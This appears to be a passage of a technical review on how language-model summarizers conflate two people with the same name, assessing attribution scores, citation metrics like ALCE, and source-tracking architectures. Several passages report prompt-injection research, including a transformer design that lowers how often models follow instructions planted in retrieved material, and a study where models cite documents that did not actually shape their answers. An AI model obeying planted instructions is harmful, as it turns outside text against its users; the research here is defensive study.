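| "Clara Voss, an engineer in Lindau, reported a leak." | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| "Clara Voss was suspended after reporting a leak." | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| "An engineer named Clara Voss reported a leak six days before an inspector of the same name was suspended." | 0.010 | 0.00008 | 0.00006 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

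The first sentence depends only on document A. The second conflates the two documents and the third legitimately synthesizes them, but each depends heavily on both, because the leak appears only in document A and the suspension only in document B.

More accurate measurement would not solve this, because a removal score depends only on how likely the model is to write the sentence with each combination of documents. If a true sentence and a false one have the same probabilities, they get the same scores, regardless of what the documents show about who is who. Attention-based scores have the same limit if they are meant to predict removal effects. Conflated sentences might still tend to get unusual scores, for example because the model assigns them lower probabilities, but a researcher would need many labelled examples of conflated and accurate sentences to find out.

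Removing smaller pieces of text, such as only "an engineer in Lindau" and "an inspector in Ulm", might reveal more. A model that used those details to tell the women apart should then become much more likely to write the conflated sentence. If the probability barely changed, the model had probably ignored them. But whoever ran this test would have to know which details distinguish the women, and so would already have the information needed to recognise the error.

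### Flagging sentences for an identity check

Attribution could still help by narrowing what to check. A tool could trace each phrase separately, linking "suspended" to document B and "reporting a leak" to document A. It could then flag any sentence that applies facts from different documents to one person. A human or a second model would compare the documents and decide whether they describe the same person. Checking only whether each phrase has support would repeat the weakness of FActScore.

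Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some support for this kind of division of labour in the ContextCite study. They gave Llama 3 8B the passages most responsible for its answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better with these passages than with the whole context. The researchers did not test conflation, and an identity check would probably need more text. For example, the sentence about the suspension might score highest while the word "inspector" appeared two sentences earlier, so the checker should see both documents in full.

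The flag would miss some conflations. If attribution finds each of two contributing documents 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time. A summary can also spread the error over two sentences: "Clara Voss is an engineer in Lindau. She was suspended on 9 May." When a tool scores the second sentence, it holds the first one fixed, so the suspension may seem to depend on document B alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To catch the error, the tool would have to follow "she" back to the engineer and combine the sources of both sentences.

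In the Aachen case, the professor's name may have come from the search terms, since the linked articles did not contain it. A tool would therefore have to treat the user's request as another source. It would also flag many correct sentences, because sentences in a good summary often combine information from several documents.

Most people who use a commercial model cannot see its attention weights. Wang and colleagues got around this by having Llama 3.1 8B read the context together with another model's answer. On the MuSiQue questions, with three planted instructions, 68% of the passages it picked for GPT-5's answers contained planted text, compared with 69% for its own answers. But planted instructions are meant to influence any model that reads them. If one model confuses the two women and the other would not, the second model's attention may be a poor guide to how the first made the mistake.

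## Tests of whether citations prevent or reveal conflation

Unlike attention weights, citations show every reader where to look, and software can check whether the cited passage supports the sentence. But citations don't stop a model from conflating documents. Chiang and Lee told every model in their test to cite its passages, and Llama 2 13B still often merged namesakes. Citations might make the error rarer, but no published experiment seems to have counted conflations in one model's summaries with and without them, so the evidence is indirect.

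### Three ways to add citations

In the simplest design, the model cites as it writes, ending each sentence with the numbers of the passages it relies on. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, using a prompt containing numbered passages, an instruction to cite them and two sample answers. Chiang and Lee reused the prompt for their biographies.

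A system can instead add citations afterwards, by searching for the passage that best matches each finished sentence. Gao and colleagues tried this with answers that ChatGPT had written without seeing any passages. On one set of questions, the citations fully supported 27% of the sentences, compared with 74% when ChatGPT read the passages and cited as it wrote. ChatGPT wrote the first set of answers from what it had learned in training, so we can infer little from this gap about a summarizer that has read its documents.

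The remaining design chooses the passages first and then writes only from them. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects short spans from the documents and sorts them into ordered groups, each suited to one sentence. It then writes each sentence *s* from its group of spans *C* and the sentences before it:

$$s_{i+1}=\arg\max_{s}\;p(s\mid s_1,\dots,s_i,\,C_{i+1})$$

This design could still conflate the two reports about the women named Clara Voss. If the system grouped "reported a valve leak" with "was suspended on 9 May" and left out "an inspector in Ulm", the model would have no information showing that the spans concern different people.

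Whether a system adds citations while writing or afterward seems to matter fairly little. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a comparison in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote answers with citations, and a much smaller model trained to add citations then cited the same answers with the original citations removed. The F1 scores were 59.7% for Llama and 59.8% for the smaller model, whose citations were more accurate but supported fewer sentences. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, also found a trade-off between coverage and correctness, and concluded that the quality of the retrieved passages mattered most in both designs. Llama's answers contained the same conflated sentences, if any, under both sets of citations, so a citation score can change while the number of conflations stays the same.

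### How ALCE scores citations

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, ALCE, gave the field its standard measures. Both use an entailment checker, a model trained to judge whether one text establishes another. Let *C* be the passages that a sentence *s* cites, and let *φ*(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the checker decides that those passages, joined into one text, establish the sentence. Citation recall is then

$$\text{recall}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C\neq\varnothing \text{ and } \phi(C,s)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

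Citation precision looks for padding. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

In ALCE, a citation's precision is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over sentences and precision over citations.

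Suppose the summarizer of the Voss reports also has access to document C, an article about Lindau's harbour, and the checker accepts the conflated sentence.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clara Voss, an engineer in Lindau, reported a valve leak on 3 May." | A, C | 1 | A: 1, C: 0 |
| "An inspector in Ulm, also named Clara Voss, was suspended six days later." | B | 0 | B: 0 |
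| "Clara Voss was suspended after reporting a leak." | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

The summary's recall is 2/3 and its precision is 3/5. The accurate sentence about the inspector scores nothing because it doesn't cite document A, which contains the date that "six days later" depends on. The false sentence gets full marks. Without it, recall would be 1/2 and precision 1/3, so the conflation raises both scores.

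### Whether a checker would accept the sentence

Joining the passages creates this loophole. The joined text contains the name, the leak and the suspension, in the right order, so to reject the sentence the checker would have to notice that the engineer and the inspector are different women. If the model had cited only document B, the checker would probably have rejected the sentence, because B mentions no leak. So the loophole exists only when the citations are complete. Chiang and Lee argue that citation recall has the same weakness as FActScore.

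No published test appears to give a checker two joined documents about people with the same name and a sentence that merges those people, but research on related errors gives some reason for concern. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examines how a checker compares a claim with sentences from a Wikipedia page about a different subject. Such a page usually neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The checker instead reported contradictions much more often than support, apparently because it treated both texts as being about the same thing. With the Voss reports, the same error could lead a checker to accept a sentence that merges the two women, or to flag it for the wrong reason by treating "inspector" as contradicting "engineer".

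Errors of reference, such as a "she" that points to the wrong person, come closer to conflation. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) reports that every entailment method it tested gave sentences with these errors relatively high scores. *StepGap* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a checker for multi-step questions. The checker sometimes passed a step because the evidence shared words with the claim, even though the fact itself was missing. That analysis covers only 25 errors.

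General accuracy figures don't show whether a citation checker catches conflation. Gao and colleagues found that their checker agreed with human judges on 85% of recall decisions, but didn't report separate figures for answers about namesakes. The judges also read the cited passages together, so they too could have conflated namesakes. Rawte and colleagues list F1 scores for the same checker that range from 55% to 86% across seven datasets, so its reliability depends heavily on the material.

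Using the checker to choose answers makes its mistakes matter more. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. In the sample judged by humans, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by ALCE's own measure, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% by the judges' measure. Selecting answers this way would not penalize a conflated sentence that the checker accepts.

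Requiring a single document to support each sentence would close the loophole, but it would also reject legitimate synthesis, including "six days later". A better approach is to use the checks ALCE already runs to find sentences that two documents support together but neither supports alone. Such sentences must combine the documents, and software could flag them all for an identity check without access to the model's attention weights.

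### Support and actual use

A cited passage may support a sentence without having influenced it. Suppose a model uses its parametric knowledge to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this citation correct but not faithful. They consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Removal tests measure the causal effect, while ALCE measures only support.

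Researchers looked for unfaithful citations in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered real search questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and ran the model again. A phrase of two to four tokens is no evidence for a claim, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words.

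| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for another fact | 55% |

These figures cover cases in which the model repeated the original statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time. Wallat and colleagues take the results as evidence that the model often chooses an answer first and looks for support afterwards. They also write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured citations of documents they had altered, so it can't give the rate for ordinary answers. A relevant passage about penguins might seem to support the answer once it contains "Emperor penguin", in which case the model would be misreading evidence rather than justifying an answer it already had. However, Command R+ drafts its answer without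 citations before producing a version with them, which makes it more likely that it looks for support afterwards.

The result still matters for namesakes, because a report about the other Clara Voss looks relevant and shares the right words. If a model wrote that the engineer was suspended, it could cite document B because "Clara Voss" and "suspended" both appear there. A faithful citation wouldn't correct the sentence either, because both reports may well have influenced it.

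### Newer citation methods

Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, tried to tie citations more closely to the writing process. Their method, LoDIT, places an unusual token such as "AA" or "BB" before and after each document. These labels are part of the vocabulary, so the model gives each one a score whenever it chooses a word. LoDIT reads that score, *ℓ*, as a measure of how much the label's document contributed to the word. It cites document *k* for a sentence of *n* tokens if the score is high for more than three quarters of them:

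$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\ell_{jk}>3]>0.75$$

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoDIT on about 20,000 examples and compared it with the same model trained to write ordinary citations. On a measure of whether citations support the answer, the LoDIT model scored 53 and the ordinary-citation model scored 40 for questions that need long explanations. The LoDIT model scored lower on the other two datasets, 83 against 85 and 42 against 51. It also had two additional sources of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its labels.

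Scores for individual words could help find conflation if they linked "suspended" to document B and "leak" to document A. But training sets the same target for every word in a sentence, so when a sentence cites both documents, the model learns to give both labels a high score throughout the sentence.

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and to label how it used them. The label is "quotation" if the sentence copies or closely follows the source, "compression" if it condenses one or more source sentences, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from them. A correct summary of the Voss reports would label "six days later" as an inference from both documents.

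A prediction counted as right only if the document, the sentence and the label for the type of use all matched the reference. GenProve's F1 score was 51.2%, compared with 44.6% for GLM-4.5, the best of 14 other models, and 17.9% for GPT-5. Part of GenProve's lead probably comes from its training on examples from the same dataset, since the other models had only instructions. GenProve scored 92.4% when only the document had to match, so most of its errors concerned the exact sentence or the type of use.

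The labels could show readers which sentences need an identity check, since a conflated sentence would usually be a compression or an inference. But models did worst on these two labels and best on quotation. Human experts had also corrected or removed training answers that the sources didn't fully support, so the model had few, if any, examples of conflation to learn warning signs from.

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) corrects citations after the model has written its answer. It divides the answer at its citations, compares each part with all the retrieved documents, and replaces the citations with the closest matches. Maheshwari and colleagues audited a commercial question-answering system and found that about 80% of one model's unverifiable facts appeared in the retrieved documents, but the model had cited the wrong one. Sourcing problems also outnumbered accuracy problems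 in the European broadcasters' audit of news assistants.

On 50 questions, the two best versions scored about 15% higher than the uncorrected system on a combined measure of relevance, correctness and completeness. The gains depended on the model. For a model that already cited well, matching by keywords and relevance made the results worse, and a version trained on the company's own documents left the overall score unchanged.

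CiteFix corrects citations to the wrong source but never changes the sentence. If "Clara Voss was suspended after reporting a leak" cited the harbour article and another irrelevant page, CiteFix might replace those citations with documents A and B. The sentence would still be false, but it would be more likely to pass a citation check.

### Whether asking for citations reduces the error

An instruction to cite could make a model keep its documents apart, because it is in the context from the start and can influence everything the model writes. The citation itself usually comes too late to help. A model that cites at the end of a sentence has already written the claim, such as "was suspended after reporting a leak", so the citation could prevent a later error but not one in that sentence, unless the model reasons or drafts before giving its answer. Choosing the passages before writing the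 claim has a better chance of preventing a conflation if the chosen text includes the details that identify each person.

Asking people where a memory came from reduces some of their errors, but the comparison with citations fails because the order of events differs. In those experiments, people answered the source question before committing to a claim. They were also asked about one object at a time, and knowing the source of each detail doesn't establish whether two reports describe the same person.

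Albarede and colleagues came closest to comparing results with and without citations when they tested Llama 3.1 8B before training it. The standard prompt asked for citations, while theirs labeled the documents instead. The table gives their scores for answer correctness with the labels before and after each document.

| Type of question | Citations requested | No citations requested |
|---|---|---|
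| Ambiguous questions with several answers | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| Questions that ask for a list | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Questions that need long explanations | 29.5 | 30.4 |

The model did slightly better when it wasn't asked for citations, though the labels might account for the difference. The scores also measure only whether the right answers appear, not whether the model attributed them to the right people. At most, they suggest that asking for citations doesn't greatly improve what a small model writes.

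Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, ran a better-controlled comparison on summaries of several news articles. Guan's system, CAMS, breaks every document into short claims, each with a verbatim quotation, groups the claims that say the same thing, and writes a summary from selected groups. In the standard version, the model ends each sentence with labels for the groups it used. In the other, it writes without labels, and a separate step adds citations afterwards. Citation precision was 84% with labels and 79% without, and the version without labels left 11% of its sentences uncited. Guan concludes that adding labels during writing guarantees a citation for every sentence but contributes little to accuracy. The comparison scored only the citations, so it doesn't show whether the labels changed how often the model combined facts wrongly.

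Guan lists wrongly merged claims among the ways CAMS can fail. Before merging two claims, CAMS checks that each implies the other, which raised the share of correct pairs from 71% to 90%. If two documents each reported the suspension of a different Clara Voss, the claims would pass this check unless they kept the women's occupations or towns. CAMS tries to restore such details, but Guan acknowledges that it sometimes restores the wrong ones.

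Training a model to cite better can make its answers worse. When Wei and colleagues rewarded GenProve only for its citations, its F1 score for sources rose from 51% to 60%, but its BLEU score, which measures wording shared with the reference answers, fell from 42 to 25. Neither score measures conflation, but the result is a reason not to judge a text by its citation scores.

### Whether citations help readers find it

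The evidence that citations speed up checking is stronger. Guan had three annotators check 255 claims from each of three systems without knowing which system had produced each claim.

| What the citation points to | Time per claim | Claims judged fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| A passage or whole document | 31 seconds | 68% |
| Selected spans (Attribute First) | 14 seconds | 82% |
| Quotations behind each claim (CAMS) | 9 seconds | 89% |

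CAMS takes 65 seconds longer to produce a summary but saves a checker 22 seconds per claim compared with the coarsest citations, so checking three claims makes up for the extra time. Guan attributes most of the saving to citing short pieces of text. CAMS cited an average of 22 tokens per claim, and the system with selected spans cited 34.

Short citations could hide a conflation. A reader can use a quotation such as "Voss was suspended on 9 May" to confirm part of a summary's sentence in a few seconds, but the quotation leaves out that this Voss was an inspector in Ulm. Guan didn't test whether annotators noticed when a sentence merged two people. To give annotators a fair chance of noticing, a citation would need to show the words that identify each person as well as those that support the claim.

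A reader also needs citations to both documents. Guan tested whether systems could find all the sources for 450 statements, each supported by at least two documents. When given the statements, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. Adding citations after writing made the results worse, because the search tended to return only the single best match.

Guan's annotators were assigned to check every claim, but none of these studies recorded how often ordinary readers open a citation. Conflation takes more work to catch than most errors because readers have to compare two sources. If a reader opened each citation 20% of the time, independently, they would open both Voss reports only 4% of the time. A reader who opened only document B would find that a Clara Voss had been suspended, and might not check further.

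## Experiments with architectures that track or separate sources

Citations leave the reader to compare sources. Researchers have also built systems that track where information came from by marking every token with its source, reading each document separately, or storing claims and their sources in a database outside the network. Each method can preserve the fact that "suspended" came from document B, but does not determine whether the Clara Voss in document B is the same woman as the one in document A. No published experiment appears to have measured whether any of these methods reduces conflation.

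| Design | Where it records origin | How the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on tokens | In numbers added to each token's state or to the attention scores | Later layers may dilute the mark, or two documents may have the same one |
| Separate reading | In each document's stored states, which contain nothing from the other documents | The model draws on all the documents when it writes |
| External records | In a list of claims, each with its source | The system may restore the wrong name to a claim, or treat two people as one |

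### Marking each token with its origin

A segment embedding is a learned vector, or list of numbers, that the system adds to the initial state of every token in a segment. It marks origin more directly than the text tags that developers put around documents. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes one version, Instructional Segment Embedding, which gives the same vector to all tokens with the same role in a conversation.

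Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, extended this idea in their Provenance-Aware Transformer. They designed it to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and it has four labels: the operator's instructions, the model's own output, the user's text and outside material. The application assigns the labels, so the network does not have to infer them from the wording. For a token *t* with label *r*, the initial state is

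$$x=E_{\text{token}}[t]+\alpha\,E_{\text{origin}}[r]$$

The number *α* is a gate that controls the strength of the mark, starting at 0.1 and changing in training. The gate matters because the network rescales the sum of the token's vector and the mark before using it. A mark of length 0.1 is a tenth as long as a token vector of length 1. If training increases the token's vector to length 5, the mark is only a fiftieth as long, unless *α* grows too.

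Zhang and colleagues also add a learned bias, *B*, to the attention score between each pair of tokens:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The bias depends only on the two tokens' labels and is the same in every layer and attention head. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a bias of −2 cuts a token's weight to about 14% of what it was, and a bias of −7 cuts it to about 0.1%, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The researchers started with a strongly negative bias wherever the user's text or the model's output would draw on outside material.

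They measured how often a model followed instructions in outside material that it should have ignored. Llama 3 8B did so in 0.7% of cases on a test similar to the training data, and in 72% when they set the bias to zero but kept the origin vectors. The vectors alone were therefore not enough to reliably stop this model from following such instructions. But the model was trained with the bias, and one trained without it might have made better use of the vectors.

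Training on the same data without the new components lowered the rate to 0.8%, almost as low as with the full design. The components made a clearer difference on three unfamiliar tests, where the rates were 0.3% to 8.6% without them and at most 0.03% with them.

This design would not suit a summarizer as it stands. Documents A and B would both have the label for outside material, so the bias would suppress the text the model has to summarize. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can add more labels. A summarizer could have one for each document, with a mild negative bias between documents. Training would need to assign these labels at random so that the model does not learn a particular meaning for "document 1".

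A mark can also fade inside the network. *Give it Space!* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) studied vectors that mark a token's position, which work similarly to origin marks. In a small six-layer network trained to fill in missing words, position vectors added to the tokens came to encode the structure of the text, such as its division into sentences, but most of this information disappeared in the final layer. A second network reserved 48 of its 768 numbers per token for position and did not use them to predict words. It kept the structural information and did about as well on standard language tests. An origin mark might also last longer if some numbers were reserved for it, though nobody seems to have tried this with documents.

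### Reading documents separately

A block mask keeps information from document A out of the states for document B. Suppose document A is "Engineer Voss", document B is "Inspector Voss", and the request is "Summarize both". In the table, each row is a token the network is processing, and a 1 means that this token can use information from the token in that column.

| | Engineer (A) | Voss (A) | Inspector (B) | Voss (B) | Summarize | both |
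|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voss (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspector (B) | **0** | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voss (B) | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarize | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the mask, the four bold zeros would be ones. With it, the state at the second "Voss" can contain information from "inspector" but not from "engineer". Every layer uses the same mask, so information from "engineer" can't reach that state indirectly either. The mask is equivalent to setting the previous design's bias between documents to minus infinity.

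The last two rows and the row for each word of the summary contain only ones up to the current token. The mask therefore keeps information from document A out of document B's states, but the model can still combine the two documents as it writes.

Separate reading might make some conflations more likely. In ordinary reading, the network can compare "inspector" with "engineer" when it reaches document B and record there that this is a different Voss. With the mask, it can't make that comparison until it processes the request or writes the summary.

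*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) uses this mask so that a system can save time by storing a document's states and reusing them for other requests. The researchers adjust the stored states so that the documents occupy successive positions, then train the model to work with the mask. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly.

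| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading, trained on the same data | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Separate reading, not trained for it | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Separate reading, trained for it | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 |
| The model in the row above, switched to ordinary reading | 73.6 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 76.2 |

The last two rows compare the two ways of reading within one model. Ordinary reading was better by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA both have questions that require several documents. The gap was largest on HotpotQA, but it was smaller on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on Natural Questions. The loss in comparison across documents therefore seems modest after training. These scores don't measure conflation, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere.

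### Combining documents one word at a time

Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, separate the documents further. Their system runs one copy of the model for each document and another with no document. Each copy scores every possible next token. For document *k*, the system adjusts the score *s*ₖ as follows:

$$\hat s_k=(1+\beta)\,s_k-\beta\,s_0+\gamma\log r_k$$

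Here *s*₀ is the score from the copy with no document, so the first two terms favour tokens that the document makes more likely. The relevance score *r*ₖ comes from the search component, and *β* and *γ* set the strength of the adjustments. The system picks the token with the highest adjusted score from any copy and adds it to the text that all the copies continue.

This gives each word a recorded origin, since the system knows which copy supplied the winning score. It does not prevent conflation. Suppose the copy that reads document B has supplied "Clara Voss was suspended", and the next word is "after". Both copies now have to continue "Clara Voss was suspended after". With *β* = 0.5 and equal relevance scores, invented numbers might look like this:

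| Copy | Next word | Score with document | Score without document | Adjusted score, before relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | "reporting" | 6 | 2 | 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 8.0 |
| Document B | "an" | 4 | 3 | 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 |

The system chooses "reporting", and the copy that reads document A can then supply the leak. The resulting sentence conflates the two documents, although no copy of the model saw both. Software could still flag the mid-sentence switch from B to A for an identity check.

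In tests with 90 retrieved documents per question, Mistral Nemo scored 66 on HotpotQA and 34 on MuSiQue with one version of this method, compared with 64 and 28 when all the documents were in a single context. Another method, which merges the separately read states without further training, scored 27 on HotpotQA and 11 on MuSiQue. On QAMPARI, a single context did slightly better than the first method, 74 to 71. A system that summarized each document and then combined the summaries scored 85 on QAMPARI, but did worse than a single context on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

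The researchers included one summarization test, which used meeting transcripts. Qwen3 8B scored 22.9 with their method and 22.0 with ordinary reading. Each test item had one relevant document and two unrelated ones, and the test's standard score compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would keep facts about two similar people separate.

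### Competition between documents that the model read separately

A block mask doesn't stop documents from competing for attention when the model later attends to them. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this by testing how well BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, finds the right source. The model reads each document separately, with a random four-digit code before and after the text, and then has to give the code of the document that best answers a question.

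On questions from MS MARCO, BlockSearch identified the right document 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents, but 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

A simple calculation shows why. If one document's attention score exceeds those of the other *N* − 1 documents by *g*, its share of the weight is

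$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+N-1}$$

With *g* = 6, the right document's share of attention is 45% among 500 documents and 4% among 10,000. It still has the highest score, but the many small weights on the others add up. Multiplying the scores by log *N* helps because the right document's advantage then grows with the number of documents. This scaling, together with a limit on how many documents the model attends to, raised the result on MS MARCO from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model.

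Similar documents can interfere with each other even when there are only two. *MaSRead* (2026) tested a system that stores text fragments as internal states. The system retrieved the right value every time from a fragment read alone, and 97% of the time when an unrelated fragment was added. Accuracy fell to about 40% when the second fragment shared the first one's template, and in most of the errors the system returned the second fragment's value. This fits the prediction that similarity increases conflation, although the task was to retrieve single values rather than write summaries.

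The system's remedy is to select relevant fragments by their wording, but this can leave out one the answer needs. In one set of 100 problems, each answer required a price, a discount rule and a group size. The price fragment shared no key words with the question, so the system missed it every time.

*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) is the closest test of confusion about whose fact is whose. Two copies of one model, here called Lambda and Theta, each read a card about choosing a delivery service. Lambda's card set fast delivery as its priority, and Theta's set reliability. Only Lambda's card mentioned a Thursday surcharge. Xu then let Theta's attention heads draw on Lambda's stored states as well as Theta's own, and asked Theta multiple-choice questions.

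| Set-up | Qwen3 4B: gives Lambda's priority as its own | Llama 3.1 8B: gives Lambda's priority as its own |
|---|---|---|
| No access to Lambda's states | 0% | 0% |
| Lambda's states at the same positions as Theta's | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Lambda's states placed before Theta's | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| A signed text message from Lambda | 0% | 0% |

In both arrangements of the stored states, Theta gave the right surcharge every time, so it had access to the facts on Lambda's card. But it often mixed up which priority belonged to whom, even though that card named Lambda. Rewriting the card in the third person made little difference. The confusion also affected facts about a third party. When the two cards gave different priorities for a bystander called Robin, Theta gave the one on Lambda's card about half the time.

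Placing Lambda's states first reduced the errors greatly in Qwen but only slightly in Llama. It also made Theta less likely to name Lambda's priority correctly when asked. Theta apparently gave less weight to what it had read on Lambda's card but did not get better at linking that information to Lambda.

These results raise a question about systems such as BlockSearch, which gives every document the same starting position. But BlockSearch was trained with this arrangement, whereas Xu's models were not trained with shared states. Nobody has yet run a similar test on a model trained to read documents separately.

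### Keeping records outside the network

A system can also extract claims from the documents and store each one with its source and an identifier for the person. This resembles how a reader might tag every fact, except that software stores the tags.

| Claim | Source | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Voss reported a valve leak on 3 May | Document A | A1: engineer, Lindau |
| Clara Voss was suspended on 9 May | Document B | B1: inspector, Ulm |

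The system could then combine the claims in a statement about one woman only if a separate step had matched A1 with B1. This makes the decision about identity explicit, so a person can inspect and correct it.

CAMS, Guan's summarizer, keeps part of such a record. It stores each claim with a quotation, which software then locates in the document, but it doesn't store an identifier for the person. Guan tested CAMS on sets of news articles and measured how often the steps went wrong.

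| Step | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a claim | The quotation does not support it | 10%, or 6% after filtering |
| Making the claim understandable alone | The system restores a wrong name, time or place | 12% |
| Finding the quotation | The system finds the wrong occurrence | 4% |
| Grouping claims | The system merges claims that differ | 3% |
| Grouping claims | The system leaves equivalent claims apart | 21% |

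The 12% of claims with a wrongly restored detail matter most for conflation, because a wrong name is recorded alongside a genuine quotation. If errors are independent, a sentence that combines two claims has a 23% chance of including at least one such error (1 − 0.88²). Grouping is more cautious. It makes few false matches but misses many real ones, which mostly leads to repetition.

The 3% doesn't measure how often CAMS confuses namesakes. The articles in each set covered related news, and probably few of them involved two people with the same name. CAMS could also conflate the two women without merging any claims, by putting the leak and the suspension in one sentence. Its final check splits a sentence into separate facts and looks for support for each in the cited passages, so it has the same weakness as FActScore.

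Other systems do match people and organisations. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a summarizer that merges two entities when their similarity reaches a set threshold. If similarity depends mainly on names, the system would merge the two women named Clara Voss before the model wrote anything.

*MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news, calls wrongly merging two names a "false hit" and failing to merge two that belong together a "false miss". It gives "Lalu Prasad" and "Lalu Prasad Yadav" as two names for one politician that a system should merge. A higher threshold for merging reduces false hits but causes more false misses. *Less is More* (2025) argues that if a system never merges names, facts from different passages stay unconnected, and a database of linked facts then has no advantage over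 searching the passages themselves.

Small error rates can add up when a system compares many records. Suppose the database holds five records about the engineer and four about the inspector, which makes 20 possible false matches. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, independently, and one is enough to merge the two women, the chance of a merger is

$$1-0.99^{20}=0.18$$

One mistake would then affect all nine records. CAMS reduces a similar risk for claims by comparing groups by their average similarity, so a single close pair is not enough to merge two groups.

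Some evidence suggests that structured records help a system connect information across documents. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared three systems on five questions that required matching entities across documents, asking each question three times. A system that used a graph of linked records answered correctly on all 15 attempts, compared with 14 for a system that queried a database and 6 for an ordinary passage search. But the graph system's queries needed repair on every attempt, and five questions are too few for a reliable error rate. On other questions, the database system made the same error six times because it matched records by name.

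### Whether text can establish its own origin

All these designs depend on having the right source label in the first place. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of provenance:

- Claimed provenance is a statement in the text about where it came from.
- Role-based provenance is the text's place in the conversation format, such as a user's message or a tool's output.
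- Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone has established by means outside the text.

They show that a model cannot always identify a text's origin from the text itself. If the same text could have come from either of two sources, nothing in it can settle which one it did come from. How well a model can guess depends on how differently the sources write. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₀ be the probabilities of each possible text *T* from the two sources. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

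$$P_{\text{error}}=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\sum_T|Q_1(T)-Q_0(T)|\right)$$

Suppose the heading "Lindau works report" appears on 90% of texts from the works and 30% of texts from elsewhere. A reader who can judge a text's source only by whether it has the heading will be wrong at least 20% of the time. If other writers start to use the heading just as often, the error rate rises to 50%, the same as guessing.

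Models respond to claimed provenance. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer. All nine accepted the same wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". The median difference was about 18 percentage points. A phrase such as "according to the works report" could similarly affect how a summarizer treats a claim in document B, even if the works never reported it.

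A summarization system can avoid this problem for whole documents because the source file of each token is available. It can preserve that information by marking tokens, processing documents separately or using a database, rather than inferring the source from the wording. This identifies the document each token came from, but not the people mentioned in it.

### A comparison that would measure conflation

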